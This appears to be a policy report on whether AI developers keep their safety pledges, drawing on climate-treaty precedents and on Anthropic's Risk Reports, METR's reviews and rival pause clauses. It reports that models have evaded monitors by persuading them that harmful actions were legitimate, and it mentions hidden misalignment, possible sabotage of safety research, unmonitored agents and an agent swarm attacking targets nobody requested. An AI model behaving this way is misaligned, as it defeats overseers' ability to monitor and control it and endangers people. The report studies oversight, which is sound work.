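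None of these three decisions clearly shows a voluntary pledge forcing a company to hold back a model. Pledges may not matter much, and companies may hold back when they are worried enough, whatever they have signed. But pledges could also have helped indirectly. OpenAI could shelve a model for failing alignment tests only because it had people running those tests and standards to compare the results with, and safety frameworks commit companies to having both.

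The public record can't show which of these is right, partly because kept promises are more likely to appear in it than broken ones. Companies have good reason to announce that they held a model back for safety. If a company released a model that it should have held back under its own framework, outsiders would learn of it only from a leak or a very candid report.

### Does cost or wording matter more?

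Two simple explanations could account for most of this record. Companies may keep promises that are easy to fulfill and break hard ones, or they may keep precise promises and neglect vague ones. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a promise that is easy to fulfill is often easy to word precisely.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a document by a certain date, which is a precise promise that requires little sacrifice. They also promised to halt work on a model if its risk was "intolerable" by their own definition, which is vague and would require a much larger sacrifice. Companies did much better on the document. Both explanations predict this, whether companies keep promises because they are easy or because they are precise, so the Seoul record can't show which one is right.

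Wang and colleagues offer a better test, because their 30 questions cover promises that vary in both how easy they are to keep and how precise they are. The table below gives one example of each combination and the number of the sixteen companies that earned the point. Which promises count as easy to keep or precise is a matter of judgement.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Report what the model can do: 16 | Advance AI safety research: 12 |
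| **Costly** | Red-team for all the risks listed in the pledge: 2 | Give safety teams real power: 2 |

Cost makes a much bigger difference than precision in these examples. The count is fourteen companies lower for the costly precise example than for the cheap precise one, and ten lower for the costly vague example than for the cheap vague one. Precise and vague examples at the same cost level differ by at most four companies.

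Cost is clearly not the only thing that affects whether companies keep a promise. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI, which is vague but needn't cost much. Half the companies got nothing for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although a bug bounty is easy to describe and affordable for a large company. Companies have a good reason to publicise bounties, since nobody will claim one they haven't heard of, so these zeros probably mean the companies had no bounty covering their AI systems.

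The commitment on public reporting offers the cleanest comparison. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. The two promises are about equally precise and both call for publication, so neither vague wording nor secrecy explains the gap. The obvious difference is that describing a model's abilities advertises it, while a safety evaluation takes money to run and may embarrass the company. Some of the other eleven companies may have thought their models too weak to need a safety evaluation, so the gap could overstate the effect of expense and embarrassment.

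Secrecy is a bigger problem for the rest of the scores. Costly promises, such as protecting model weights, often involve work that a company has reason to keep secret, and the researchers gave no credit for undisclosed work. This could partly explain why costly promises scored lower.

The individual cases also suggest that companies are more likely to keep promises that demand less of them. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was demanding and fairly precise, and by the available accounts OpenAI broke it. xAI's promise to publish a framework by a deadline took little work to fulfil, and xAI did publish one, though late. Mistral and Z.ai may have published nothing because a framework could restrict them more than it would other companies. Both offer models that anyone can download, and a company can't recall such a model or add safeguards to copies that others already have. A framework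 with a serious risk limit might one day stop them from releasing their main product.

A simple count of known breaches also makes vague promises look too reliable compared with precise ones, because breaches of vague promises are harder to prove. Journalists could report that xAI had missed its deadline because xAI had named one. If it had promised a final version "in due course", they would have had no missed deadline to report. Similarly, it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "advance AI safety research", and Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt on such wording.

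An if-then commitment also has to specify what the company will do once the condition is met, because otherwise the company can do whatever it likes. METR notes that xAI relies more heavily than most developers on numerical benchmarks, so its framework is clearer than most about when a model has become too risky. But the Future of Life Institute found that nothing in the framework connects crossing a limit to a decision about release, and called the limits "effectively non-binding".

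To properly separate the effect of a promise's burden from that of its precision, researchers would need several burdensome, exactly worded promises whose conditions had publicly been met, and there are hardly any on record. The next test, the 2026 accord's promise of outside auditors, won't help much either. It is precise and much less burdensome than holding back a model, so both explanations predict that the companies will keep it.

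## What reporting and outside checks change

AI developers have a better record on publishing than on most of their other promises. Publishing should help them keep the others too, because a company that has to report a failure has a reason to avoid one. But this works only if the company discloses what it did, somebody checks the disclosure, and an audience notices the result and penalizes failure, for example by taking its business elsewhere.

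Small weaknesses in the chain compound quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. Breaking a promise then costs the company money only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If that cost is $100 million, the expected loss is about $41 million, so the company has no financial reason to keep a promise that costs $50 million. Making one step completely reliable raises the expected loss to $51 million, which is just enough. If any step never works, the expected loss is zero.

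### What countries and companies disclose

Under Kyoto, industrialised countries filed an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions every year, source by source and using common methods. Developing countries reported far less often. Under the Paris Agreement, nearly every country is expected to report every two years, including on progress towards its own target, though developing countries may give less detail if they lack the capacity. The first of these reports were due at the end of 2024, and only about half of the members had filed by then or soon afterwards. Some of the others weren't in breach, because the poorest countries and small island states may file when they choose. Even so, other countries can't use the reporting system to check a member's progress until it files.

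Most of what AI developers disclose appears in the model cards (or system cards) they publish with new models, which cover each model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it introduced when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026. Each one covers all the models the company has released and gives an overall judgement of the risk that remains after safeguards. It also covers models used only internally if they pose significantly more risk than the released ones, and Anthropic counts any model that does large-scale research without human involvement among these. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it argues partly that competitors create much the same danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund note that no other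 frontier developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

The second of these reports, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed things that outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves. Anthropic was using a model called Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it. The company also admitted to a gap in the bioweapon safeguards it had announced in May 2025, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters had not been running on its contractors' chats for the first eleven months, though until the report came out the company appeared to have kept its promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further disclosures, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources without anyone monitoring them.

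Anthropic doesn't publish everything in its Risk Reports. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, it aims to keep redactions to a minimum but may remove material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or protect someone's privacy. These are only examples, so it may have other reasons too. (The company changed its rules on redaction and review between February and August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).)

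A public version can be accurate and still mislead readers. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Although 1.97 is less than two, the public wording suggests a comfortable margin, and the private figures show almost none. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly justifies the wording.

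### Who checks the disclosure

Under the Kyoto Protocol, if a country left out a source of emissions or estimated it badly, and didn't fix the problem, expert reviewers could replace the figure with a cautious estimate of their own. A country that left out its landfill sites could therefore end up with a higher total than if it had measured them properly. This gave governments a reason to report carefully, even if they had no interest in the climate.

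Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have less power. They check whether a country's report is complete and consistent and help the country improve the next one, but they may not judge whether the country's target or policies are good enough.

Checking a developer's claims is harder, because a reviewer who doubts that a risk is "low" has no figure to correct and can only say that the argument for it is weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers most companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. They could then judge the evaluators as well. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was thorough or went easy on the company.

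Under version 3.0 of the RSP, outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. For now, this means one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right.

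A heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold therefore needs no outside review. Anthropic also judges whether a report meets each condition. Its staff provide a real but internal check, because they can see the unredacted report and object if they think the public version hides too much.

If both conditions are met, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The reviewer assesses the redactions as well as the argument. Under Kyoto, but not here, the UN climate secretariat chose the reviewers. A company that picks its own reviewer can avoid those it expects to be harsh, although a lenient reviewer would do less for its reputation.

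Anthropic has invited more review than its policy requires. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a trial review of the chemical and biological sections of the February report. It received an unredacted copy and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial outside assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies.

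### METR's October 2026 review

The most informative check so far is METR's review of the misalignment chapter in the August Risk Report. In that chapter, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a model's unintended behaviour causing a catastrophe was low as of 15 July 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review but did neither. METR didn't change any of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

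*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article on Anthropic's outside evaluators, reports that METR agreed the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. That is less reassuring, since this reason weakens as models become more capable.

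METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one. For example, Anthropic used tests of how well its models could act covertly to estimate whether a model could evade monitoring when used inside the company. METR found that the tests missed important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also involved a kind of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on its argument that similar incidents were unlikely.

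The unpublished examples changed METR's view of the safeguards but not its overall verdict. The internal version described past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded to them. After reading these, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld pieces of information. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about July's models but been too confident about the next ones.

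METR also recommended that testers attack the whole monitoring system to look for ways around it, but could not require it. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's chapter on the danger that AI might automate research in important fields. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the same chapter of the August report.

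| Review | What METR agreed with | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this |
| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment was low | The methods might not have detected a high risk |
| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

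In May, METR agreed with Anthropic, but partly because of evidence outside the report, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Such small errors are easy to correct once found, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The November objection is more serious because a company that judges whether it has crossed a threshold also controls whether the consequences apply.

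METR had much more access for its November work than for the October review, from which Anthropic removed nothing. The November work produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that study, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions mattered. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because a company will want to keep more of an evaluator's reasoning private when the evaluator has seen more confidential material.

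Anthropic's latest arrangement may help with part of this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and 春夏冬's article describe how, in October, the company gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell the public how much access it had. If Anthropic has something important removed, that statement may be the only sign outsiders get.

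### Whether anyone notices

Even a well-checked disclosure has no effect if nobody pays attention to it. The media ignored nearly all the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets. Frontier developers get far more coverage, so journalists are more likely to focus on the wrong part of a report than to ignore it.

Most coverage of the August Risk Report led with the change in Anthropic's misalignment rating, from "very low" to "low", but The Next Web argued that the gap in the bioweapon filters was the most serious thing in the document. A changed rating is easy to put in a headline, while the filter problem was in the fourth section. Problems with a test of covert behaviour are even harder to explain to a general audience, although they may matter more for judging how reliable the rating is.

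### Why shame works on some governments and not others

The last step is the least certain, because an audience can notice a failure and do nothing about it. The Paris Agreement relies heavily on audiences to react, since it has no penalty for missing a target. Its designers hoped that fear of embarrassment would lead governments to keep their promises.

Tingley and Tomz ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). Criticism from foreign countries made people more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement. The effect was larger when the criticized country had partly complied than when it had done nothing or complied fully. A government that had partly complied could reduce the effect by defending its record. Democrats were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans.

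Criticism understandably had little effect on opinion about a country that had already done everything it promised. Its weak effect on opinion about a country that had done nothing is more worrying, because pressure is most needed there. The experiments also measured survey responses, and a modest shift in opinion may not lead a government to change its policy.

Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues asked hundreds of climate diplomats and scientists where shaming was likely to work (*Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, 2023). The experts expected it to have the most influence in countries with good political institutions, a public that worries about climate change, and ambitious, credible pledges, and much less elsewhere.

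A government in the first group has voters who care if it breaks its word and ministries that can respond. A government whose voters don't care has little to lose, and one with weak institutions may be unable to respond even when embarrassed. If the experts are right, shame is most effective on the governments that least need it. Like the experts' ratings of pledges, these are opinions rather than observations.

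By the same logic, embarrassment should work best on developers that depend on a reputation for safety. Anthropic tells its customers and recruits that it is unusually careful, so evidence of weak monitoring hurts it more than it would hurt a company that never made such claims. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers or staff leave a developer after a bad safety report.

### Does reporting raise compliance?

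The best evidence that reporting alone can change behaviour comes from a British rule that, from 2013, made listed companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues found in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021) that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. But these reports were mandatory, and the study measured emissions rather than whether companies kept their promises.

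Evidence from voluntary programmes is weaker. Members of Responsible Care, who graded themselves, improved no faster than other chemical companies. More of the corporate climate targets for 2020 disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Emissions disclosure may have made failure more visible without making companies admit it.

The Kyoto Protocol shows that reporting rules work better when breaking them has a consequence. Ukraine fixed its emissions reporting within months of losing the right to trade emissions allowances, when it had many to sell. A government with none to sell would have had less reason to hurry.

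For AI, there is evidence that outside checks improve what companies report, but not yet that they improve compliance. METR found a counting error, weak tests and a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. It is too early to know whether the company will strengthen its monitoring as a result. The filter gap is also ambiguous evidence. It ended in April 2026, two months after Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports and four months before it disclosed the gap to the public. Preparing for the reports may have led staff to find the gap, or they may have found it anyway.

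Reporting mainly makes failure visible, and it raises compliance when those who fail also face consequences. Even without compliance, reporting has some value because governments and rival developers can learn from the failures it reveals.

### Does reporting discourage ambitious promises?

A company that expects outsiders to check its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's experience suggests that a demanding promise can also discourage honest reporting. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. The danger was greater because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached the threshold.

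The 2026 rewrite eased this conflict by requiring more reporting and less action. Anthropic can now say publicly that a risk is unacceptably high without having to pause. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and Anthropic doesn't treat them as hard commitments. A company that has to publish its own grades has an obvious reason to set easier goals. But Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause, so it would be wrong to blame the new reporting for the weaker promise.

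Reporting can also put a candid company at a disadvantage. Anthropic got a bad headline about 133 million unfiltered chats because it had disclosed them. A rival that publishes no comparable report could have a worse failure and get no bad press. Similarly, the two climate failures that seemed to hurt share prices were both at companies that had admitted them. If audiences treat silence as a sign of safety, companies will learn to disclose less.

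Audiences can counter this if they criticise companies for promising too little as well as for failing. The Future of Life Institute's index does this in part by grading developers that have no safety framework as well as those that do. The 2020 climate targets also show that companies will promise a lot if announcements win praise and failures go unnoticed. Better checks would probably have led some of the firms that missed their targets to announce smaller ones. That would have done the climate little harm if a firm was never going to meet the larger target, but a firm that would have tried hard and narrowly failed might have cut its emissions less.

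## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that expects its rivals to press on can make a conditional commitment, which holds or grows stronger only if others act in a stated way, instead of setting itself an easier goal. Governments have attached such conditions to climate promises since the 1990s, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written them into their safety frameworks. The climate condition that worked was one that anyone could check by counting. Under most of the others, each government decided for itself whether the rest had done enough, and the AI companies have kept the same power.

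### Less if rivals do less, or more if they do more

An escape clause lets a party do less if its rivals do less, while a matching clause binds it to do more if they do more. Suppose a developer can set its safeguards at level 6 or level 10 on an invented scale. With an escape clause, it promises level 10 but may drop to 6 if its rivals are at 6. With a matching clause, it promises level 6 but must rise to 10 if its rivals are at 10.

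The two promises lead to the same result if everyone can see what the rivals are doing, but they differ if nobody can. In that case, a developer with the escape clause has to stay at 10 until it can show that its rivals are weaker, while a developer with the matching clause may stay at 6 until somebody shows that its rivals are stronger. AI developers keep many of their safeguards and unreleased models secret, so a promise's starting level may well matter more than its condition.

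### How a joint pause starts and collapses

In a hypothetical case, five developers, A to E, are considering a pause. A will pause if at least one other developer does, B if at least two others do, C if at least three others do, and D only if all four others do. If E pauses, the other four will follow one after another, but if E doesn't, none of them will pause.

If E pauses unconditionally, A pauses too, because it needs only one other to do so. B, which needs two others, joins next, followed by C, which needs three, and D, which needs four. All five end up pausing, although only E was willing to go first.

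If E never pauses, even an existing pause among the other four ends. D needs four others to pause and has only three, so it resumes work. C then has only two of the three it needs, so it resumes too, followed by B and then A.

If E will pause only when one other developer does, nobody starts, because A and E are each waiting for another developer to pause first. But if all five agree to pause at the same time, each has four others pausing with it, and none has a reason to resume.

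| E's rule | If nobody has paused yet | If they try to pause together |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses whatever the others do | All five end up pausing | The pause holds |
| Pauses if at least one other does | Nobody pauses | The pause holds |
| Never pauses | Nobody pauses | E stays out and the pause unravels |

If E will keep its promise as long as one other company does, a pact between A and E would be enough. Each would meet the other's condition, and B, C and D would follow. An agreement between the two least demanding companies could therefore do as much as a treaty among all five, and it would be easier to negotiate.

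Small differences between the companies can greatly change how many of them pause. If C needed four others instead of three, A and B would still follow E's unconditional pause, but C and D would not. An observer might conclude that C and D were against pausing, even though both would have paused if all five had agreed to do so together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter similarly argued in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two crowds of almost identical people can behave very differently because one person is slightly more reluctant to join in.

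Developers have thresholds like these only if they would rather pause than race once enough others have paused. In the simplest kind of collective action problem they wouldn't, because each does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI may be a more hopeful case. In Carlsmith's example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

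Whether going slowly makes sense then depends on how much each country cares about winning. Suppose you value extinction at 0, a world your country leads at 100, and the more balanced world that follows if both countries go slowly at 70. If your rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 63 (a 90% chance of 70) and rushing is worth 50 (a 50% chance of 100), so you have no reason to cheat. If you value the balanced world at only 50, going slowly is worth 45, which is less than rushing, so you would rush.

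Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Both racing and restraint can be stable, so what each side expects of the other matters a great deal. Carlsmith adds that a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless. In the five-company example, that rival would be a company E that never pauses.

### What became of conditions in climate policy

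The Kyoto Protocol would not bind any country until 55 had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of being bound alone.

Fifty-five countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol by May 2002, but it took much longer to reach the required 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions, so after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, the remaining countries had 64% between them. Russia had about 17%. Without Russia, the others could reach only 47%, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

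Russia used its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol to win concessions. In late 2001 negotiators almost doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the EU agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

The condition worked in that it allowed the treaty to start without the largest emitter, which a threshold of 65% would have prevented. But it also let the last country needed demand something in return for its signature. The condition applied only to the start, so Canada's withdrawal years later didn't release any other country. AI developers could write a pause the same way, so that if one company resumed work, the others would still be bound, though they would have less reason to stay.

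The American refusal also rested on a condition. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited industrialised countries' emissions without requiring specific commitments from developing countries in the same period. The resolution wasn't binding, but the US can't ratify a treaty without the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

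Governments had already agreed in 1995 that this round of talks would put no new commitments on developing countries, so the demand was unlikely to succeed. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Bush later cited the exemption of China and India as a reason for rejecting it.

The Senate told developing countries what would happen if they refused its demand, but it didn't promise that the United States would ratify the treaty if they agreed, so the demand only resembled a matching clause. Even if China and India had accepted costly limits, the Senate could still have rejected the treaty on economic grounds.

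In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, and to 30% below if other developed countries made comparable promises and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never raised its target to 30%, because it never judged that others had done enough. According to the European Environment Agency, EU emissions were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy.

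The offer probably failed to persuade other governments for two reasons. The EU attached no numbers to "comparable" or "adequately", so they could not know what would trigger the extra cut. The reward was also small. The extra cut was ten per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions, a little over half a billion tonnes a year or roughly 1% of the world total, which was hardly enough to make the United States or China rethink its energy policy.

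Australia wrote more detailed conditions. It promised to cut emissions by 5% from 2000 levels by 2020, rising to 15% or 25% depending on what other countries agreed to do. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, a public body set up to advise on targets, concluded that other countries had done enough to meet the conditions for going beyond 5%. The government stayed at 5% anyway. The clear conditions made it possible to tell that Australia should have raised its target, but nobody could force the government to do so.

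The most common conditional climate promises are now those in countries' national plans under the Paris Agreement, known as nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Many developing countries submit two targets, one they will pursue alone and a more ambitious one that depends on foreign money, technology or training. Indonesia's 2022 plan, for example, promises to cut emissions to about 32% below their projected 2030 level, or about 43% below with international support.

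These conditions require other countries to pay rather than to make matching cuts. Rich countries had promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached that sum in 2022. The delay's effect on the conditional targets is hard to determine because the plans seldom tie a specific sum from a particular donor to a specific cut. A country that misses its harder target can blame the donors, and the donors can reply that no one told them how much they owed.

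### What experiments show about conditional promises

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people are willing to cooperate if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or put it into a common pot, where it paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6.

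Before playing, each student filled in a table showing how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more. Roughly 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave.

Many of the conditional cooperators wanted to give slightly less than the others' average. If everyone does this, contributions shrink each round even though half the group is willing to cooperate, and the 30% who give nothing speed up the decline. The pause among A to D breaks down in the same way when E refuses to join.

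The form of a negotiation also affects how much people cooperate. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had people negotiate over contributions to a shared benefit. Groups cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied to everyone than when each person made a separate one, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. The common commitment also did better than a package of commitments tailored to each person's situation, which is closer to what Kyoto attempted.

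A common commitment probably helps because each negotiator who accepts a higher number raises everyone's contribution, not just their own. AI developers have so far each written their own limits instead. But participants in the experiments play for small sums, have no shareholders, and can see exactly what everyone gave. The experiments are therefore better evidence that conditional cooperation is common than that it would survive among companies that hide most of what they do.

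### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first RSP, in 2023, had a very narrow escape clause. Williams and Freund report that the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have met that condition.

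The October 2024 version made the clause much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was on course to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

Readers could easily miss how much this changed, because the policy's opening remained firm. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

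In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that language and the implied promise to pause, to the anger of many who had relied on it. Anthropic gave three reasons that together made the old policy unworkable in its view:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It took precautions anyway, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
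- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground in the US federal government.
- One company would find it very hard, or perhaps impossible, to meet the policy's highest requirements alone.

The company had hoped that once a threshold was reached, the world would see the danger and governments would step in. So it had planned to act alone at first and with others later, but that joint action never happened. It considered defining the highest safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

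Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the promise than many critics did.

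The new policy replaced a broad promise that had an escape clause with a narrower set of unconditional promises and a few matching clauses. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 safeguards and to publish Risk Reports whatever its competitors do. The matching clauses, in an appendix to version 3.0, set out three situations in which competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. "Highly capable" there means a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, as it does in the rules on outside review.

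| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
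| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise is to use a head start to spend more time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It weakens the company's competitive position the least, because the company can stop waiting as soon as a rival gets close. For the same reason, it adds the least time for safety work when the race is close.

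The second makes Anthropic resemble developer D, the last to join. Anthropic must match its frontier competitors' care only if all of them are careful, so a single careless one cancels the obligation. The company says it expects a close race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't, and in that situation the appendix doesn't require any delay.

The policy's starting point has also changed, as Williams and Freund point out. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others fell short, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic raises if others do well or if it is far ahead. Anthropic can therefore continue with the weaker safeguards when it lacks evidence about rivals, although under the old policy the same lack of evidence was a reason to keep the stronger ones.

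In July 2026, version 3.4 softened this slightly. Anthropic added that the list doesn't stop it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list doesn't cover. This is a useful statement of intent, and Eadicicco reports that the company did pause general releases that November. But nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it commits the company only to consider pausing.

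### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI kept its requirements and added an escape clause, for use if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for using it:

- It rigorously confirms that the other developer has really done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
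- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Say that OpenAI and another careful company have the same clause and are both at level 8, while a careless rival is at level 3. Both careful companies could drop to 4, but neither could use the other's drop to justify falling further, because both would still be above the careless rival. If the rival later fell to 1, they could drop to 2. The clause would stop the careful companies from driving each other's standards down, but the least careful company would still determine how low everyone could go.

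The condition about overall risk can be a strict limit or hardly any limit, depending on what OpenAI compares. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may seem to add little risk. But if every developer reasons that way about its own release, the small increases could add up to a large risk to the public.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the escape clause. Under OpenAI's full framework, its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, is to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The four conditions don't apply to that judgment. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and the company would have no adjustment to announce.

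Even so, OpenAI's clause is more demanding than Anthropic's current policy in one respect. OpenAI may lower its requirements only after showing that a rival has released a dangerous system, not just that one might. Anthropic changed its policy before such a case arose.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies said within nine hours of each other that development should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and could advance beyond people's ability to control it. It also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an hour later Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards, and Demis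 Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed that evening.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and only the first was unconditional. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei thought this agreement would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

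Altman went a little further, saying that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators and that it didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). ABC News adds that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort.

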